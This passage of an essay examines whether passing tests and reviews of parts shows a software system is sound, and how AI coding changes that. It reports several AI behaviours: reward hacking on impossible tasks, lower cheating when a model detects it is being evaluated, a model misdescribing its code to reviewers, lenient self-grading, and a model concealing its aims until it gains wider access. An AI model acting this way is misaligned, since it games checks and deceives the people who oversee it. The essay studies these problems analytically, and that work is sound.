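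Someone still has to notice the faults that a gradual release exposes. If the shop's monitoring only counts crashes, it will record a double charge as two successful payments. To detect the fault, the monitoring has to compare charges with purchases, so whoever sets it up must already have thought of the rule missing from both modules' specifications. Some faults, such as an overload, appear only with the full number of users. They won't show up while 1% of traffic goes to the new version, so engineers have to simulate the rest or keep spare capacity until the release is complete.

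The failure must be reversible as well. The shop can refund $40 and restore the old charger the same afternoon, but it can't take back customers' card numbers once a faulty version has published them. For changes that could do irreversible damage, developers can run both versions on real requests and compare their answers, while acting only on the old version's. This again depends on having an old version whose answers are worth comparing.

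When the first failure could kill people, starting with a small release only makes a disaster less likely to happen soon. The 737 MAX had been in service for over a year when the first one crashed, and airlines kept flying it until the second crash. A developer can release a new AI model to a few users first, and should quickly learn about common faults such as wrong answers. But a model that is hiding its aims until it has wider access would also get through this stage without incident, so an uneventful first stage would not show that the model is safe.

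## Whether AI changes the problem

People built Mars Polar Lander and the 737 MAX without coding agents and reviewed the parts of both carefully, so Premise 3 is not specific to AI. If AI makes the problem worse, it must be because of how models learn to do the work, how much they produce, or what happens to the people who use them. AI could also make the problem easier, since a model can read and recheck far more than a person can.

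### Training that rewards passing the check

A programmer who knows that a module's tests are weak usually has other reasons to write it properly, but training a model with verifiable rewards favours whatever passes the tests. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts at a hard task solve it, and another 1% pass by exploiting a gap in the tests, for instance by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. Both earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely. If they increase in proportion until every attempt passes, a third of attempts will exploit the gap, up from 1% before training.

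A model can pass an impossible task only by gaming it, so such tasks are a good test for this behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of two tests, one with impossible coding problems and the other with impossible tasks on a graphical interface. The testers ran each with and without an instruction against gaming.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
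|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to game | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, no instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to game | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These tasks leave no honest way to succeed, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in its training tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. But it also reports that faulty checks in some training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that related cheating then appeared in other tasks that the developers had kept out of training. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

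Rates have continued to fall since then, at least in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. In one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also said its solution used different numbers from those in its code, which would mislead a reviewer who read only the description. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

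Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. A model that rarely cheats in tests may therefore cheat more often elsewhere.

A model can game a check only if the check has gaps, though, and some checks, such as Lean's, have very few. Hidden tests, such as the ones Luan's validator wrote, also leave less to exploit than visible ones. Better models also solve more tasks honestly. If the model in the example began with 20% honest solutions instead of 2%, gamed solutions would make up about 5% of the passes after training.

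AI does change how much evidence a passed test provides. A test suite that has worked well for years on human code has mostly been used on accidental mistakes, so its record is a poor guide to how well it will work on code from a model trained to pass tests. The same model may also write hundreds of the parts and exploit the same gap in the tests in many of them. The resulting errors would be correlated, and counting passes would not reveal them.

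### More code than people can read

In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Citing an amended version of the filing, a Chinese financial news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), adds that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Someone who spent ten minutes a day reading a colleague's code in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours a day to read that colleague's code with the same care.

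However, lines of code are a bad measure of useful work. When The Decoder reported Anthropic's earlier figure, which put second-quarter code output at eight times the 2024 level, it called the real productivity gain unclear. Code output has also grown much more than the speed of AI progress, which METR estimates has only about doubled, so each step of progress now comes with far more code to check.

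Anthropic is an extreme case, but the same strain appears elsewhere. Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, studied records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). They found that at firms using coding agents, the volume of code rose by up to 30%, review time rose by 49%, and formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13% (Cross, 2026, *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*). The increase in requests may mean that the code got worse, but it also means that reviewers were still catching problems.

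Houck (2026) reports that at Meta, the average code change accepted by a person grew by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines of code per developer (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes that someone reviewed within a day fell. The source, *What are code reviews even for?*, is a newsletter from a company that sells productivity measurement.

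One response is to have AI do the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. An agent that reviews its own work is likely to miss the same problems it missed when writing it, and it may also judge the work a little generously. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them.

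*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. Those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. That could be because AI review doesn't help much, or because the teams with the longest queues were the ones that adopted it.

Reviewers were outnumbered long before AI, as the FAA staff who oversaw Boeing were. They coped by choosing what to look at. Murphy-Hill found that AI is pushing human reviewers towards questions of design and intent, which per-step checks leave open. If automatic checks take over the line-by-line reading, people could give the whole more attention than before. But the same study found that AI also complicates this shift, because reviewers now receive larger changes, and more of them, from authors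 who take less responsibility for what they submit.

### People who no longer write the parts

People learn how a program works by writing it, and several recent experiments have measured what they lose when a model writes it instead. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their programs without looking at the code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

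The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Then everyone had to add features with only the chatbot's help. The agent group did slightly better at this because their programs were already more complete. When the researchers adjusted for this, the agent group did worse. The students who used agents still liked them, although they reported understanding their code less well.

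*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a smaller effect. In its experiment, 35 participants, including professional developers, each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a language model. The experimenters then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished the search 20% faster. Comprehension was significantly worse among participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task.

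How people use an AI tool seems to matter a great deal. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) found that GitHub Copilot improved students' performance on existing code but not their understanding of it. Compared with the others, the students who understood more had gone back 4.7 times as often to look at code after writing it. A well-designed tool can also improve understanding. The *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) describes Ivie, which attaches short explanations to code that a model has just generated. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who used an ordinary chatbot.

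All of this concerns small programs, so nobody in the two 2026 experiments had to understand a large system. The experiments also used models far weaker than today's. On a large project, each engineer writes only a small part of the code, so each may lose less understanding than the experiments suggest.

A team may lose more knowledge of its system when AI agents write the code, because every part used to have somebody who knew it. When engineers reviewed Mars Polar Lander's touchdown code, a colleague understood the sensors but wasn't in the room. If an agent wrote a module and nobody read it, the team has no one who understands it to invite to the review. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) adds that teams used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes.

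Surveys suggest that developers have noticed the problem. Only 26% of respondents in the CodeRabbit survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Another survey, reported in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), found that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for that survey. Both sponsors profit from the problem their surveys describe, so the results deserve less weight than those of the experiments.

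A developer who doesn't understand a module can ask an agent to read and explain it, which takes a minute or two. This works well for learning what the code does, but less well for learning why it was written that way if nobody recorded the reason. Rereading the lander's software, for instance, would not have revealed the false signals that were the reason for the rule about its sensors.

### What AI can check that people could not

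Some faults between parts go unnoticed because nobody has time to read everything. In Sharma's pipelines and in Boeing's description of MCAS, the relevant facts were scattered over several documents. A model can read all of them together, and reread them after every change. It could also have repeated the hazard analysis when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It might have missed the danger, but the effort required would no longer have been a reason to skip the analysis.

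AI also makes stronger checks practical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People needed far longer to verify the seL4 kernel. The two tasks differ, but if proofs become this quick to produce, teams can put contracts at joins between parts where they used to rely on convention, though somebody still has to decide what the contracts should guarantee.

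Models are already good at finding faults in finished software. In Project Glasswing, an industry effort led by Anthropic, AI found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within weeks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI编程工具催生“代码大爆炸”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Firefox's developers used it to fix 271 hard-to-find flaws. These results show that AI can outdo human review at scale, though a security flaw is often in one place and needn't involve the whole design. Anthropic has estimated that having Claude automatically review every code change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

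There is much less evidence about AI review of whole designs, but one revealing case involves a document. Before publishing its September system card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos 5 found the figures it sampled accurate but had reservations about how the material had been selected. For example, the draft described one incident in detail but covered two similar observations only in aggregate, although staff had grouped all three together. Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions and explained that it needed outside approval to describe the other two.

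A reviewer who checked the draft sentence by sentence would have had no reason to raise this, so the case counts somewhat against premise 4. But Mythos 5 was comparing the draft with what employees had already discussed, so it could find something they had left out, with little chance of finding a problem none of them had noticed.

Finding such a problem requires judging which details matter, and current models are weak at that. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, expert teams used the model on demanding scientific planning tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A fairer test of design review would start with large programs that pass all their tests and plant architectural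 faults in some of them. It would then count how many of the faults an AI reviewer finds and how often it objects to a sound design.

### What checked parts are still worth

Even if the five-step argument is entirely right, checkable parts are still an advantage. For example, a large program and a company's plan for entering a new market, assembled from a hundred AI-written memos, might each have a 60% chance of containing a faulty part and, independently, a 20% chance of a fault in how the parts fit together. The probability that each is sound would then be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

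The programmers can test their parts. If testing cuts the chance that at least one part is faulty from 60% to 2%, the program is sound with probability 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 0.78, while the probability that the plan is sound stays at 0.32. If the program is still faulty, the probability of a fault in its joins or design is 0.2/0.216, or about 93%, so the engineers know to look there first. If the plan is faulty, there is an 88% chance that at least one memo is wrong, and the company has no test to find out which.

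The programmers can also keep what they learn. Once an engineer has seen the online shop charge a customer twice, they can write a test that drops one confirmation and checks for the double charge in every later version. A company may draw a lesson from a failed plan, but it can't rerun the plan in the same market with one memo changed.

Even perfect tests of the parts can't raise the program's chance of being sound above 80%. A manager who takes the 98% chance that the parts are free of faults as the figure for the whole program will expect failure 2% of the time, when the true figure is about 22%. The memos come with no test results, so nobody would make this mistake about them.

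Before AI, people also made the mistake of trusting a whole because its parts were good, but they had more reason to. An engineer who writes excellent modules has often learned to design systems too, so good parts were some evidence of a good whole. They are weaker evidence with AI, because training has improved the checkable skills fastest. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's earlier study of maintainers' decisions also supports this.

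Success on one check can be a poor guide to success on another. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a software vendor's benchmark of 200 tasks that involved repairing security flaws. Fable 5 produced working code in 59.8% of cases but passed the security tests in only 19.0%. Someone who ran only the functional tests would have accepted many repairs that left the software insecure.

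It is less clear that people trust the whole too much. The students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues knew that they understood their code less well with the agent, but they preferred it anyway. Most of the engineers in the CodeRabbit survey admitted to some doubt, but only 14% of those surveyed said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. None of these studies tested whether a long list of passed checks makes people more willing to release a badly designed system. Researchers could test that by showing reviewers the same flawed design with and without its test results.

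Meanwhile, teams could report what their checks left out as well as what passed. For the online shop, they might report that both modules meet their specifications but that nobody has yet tested how they work together when a confirmation is lost.
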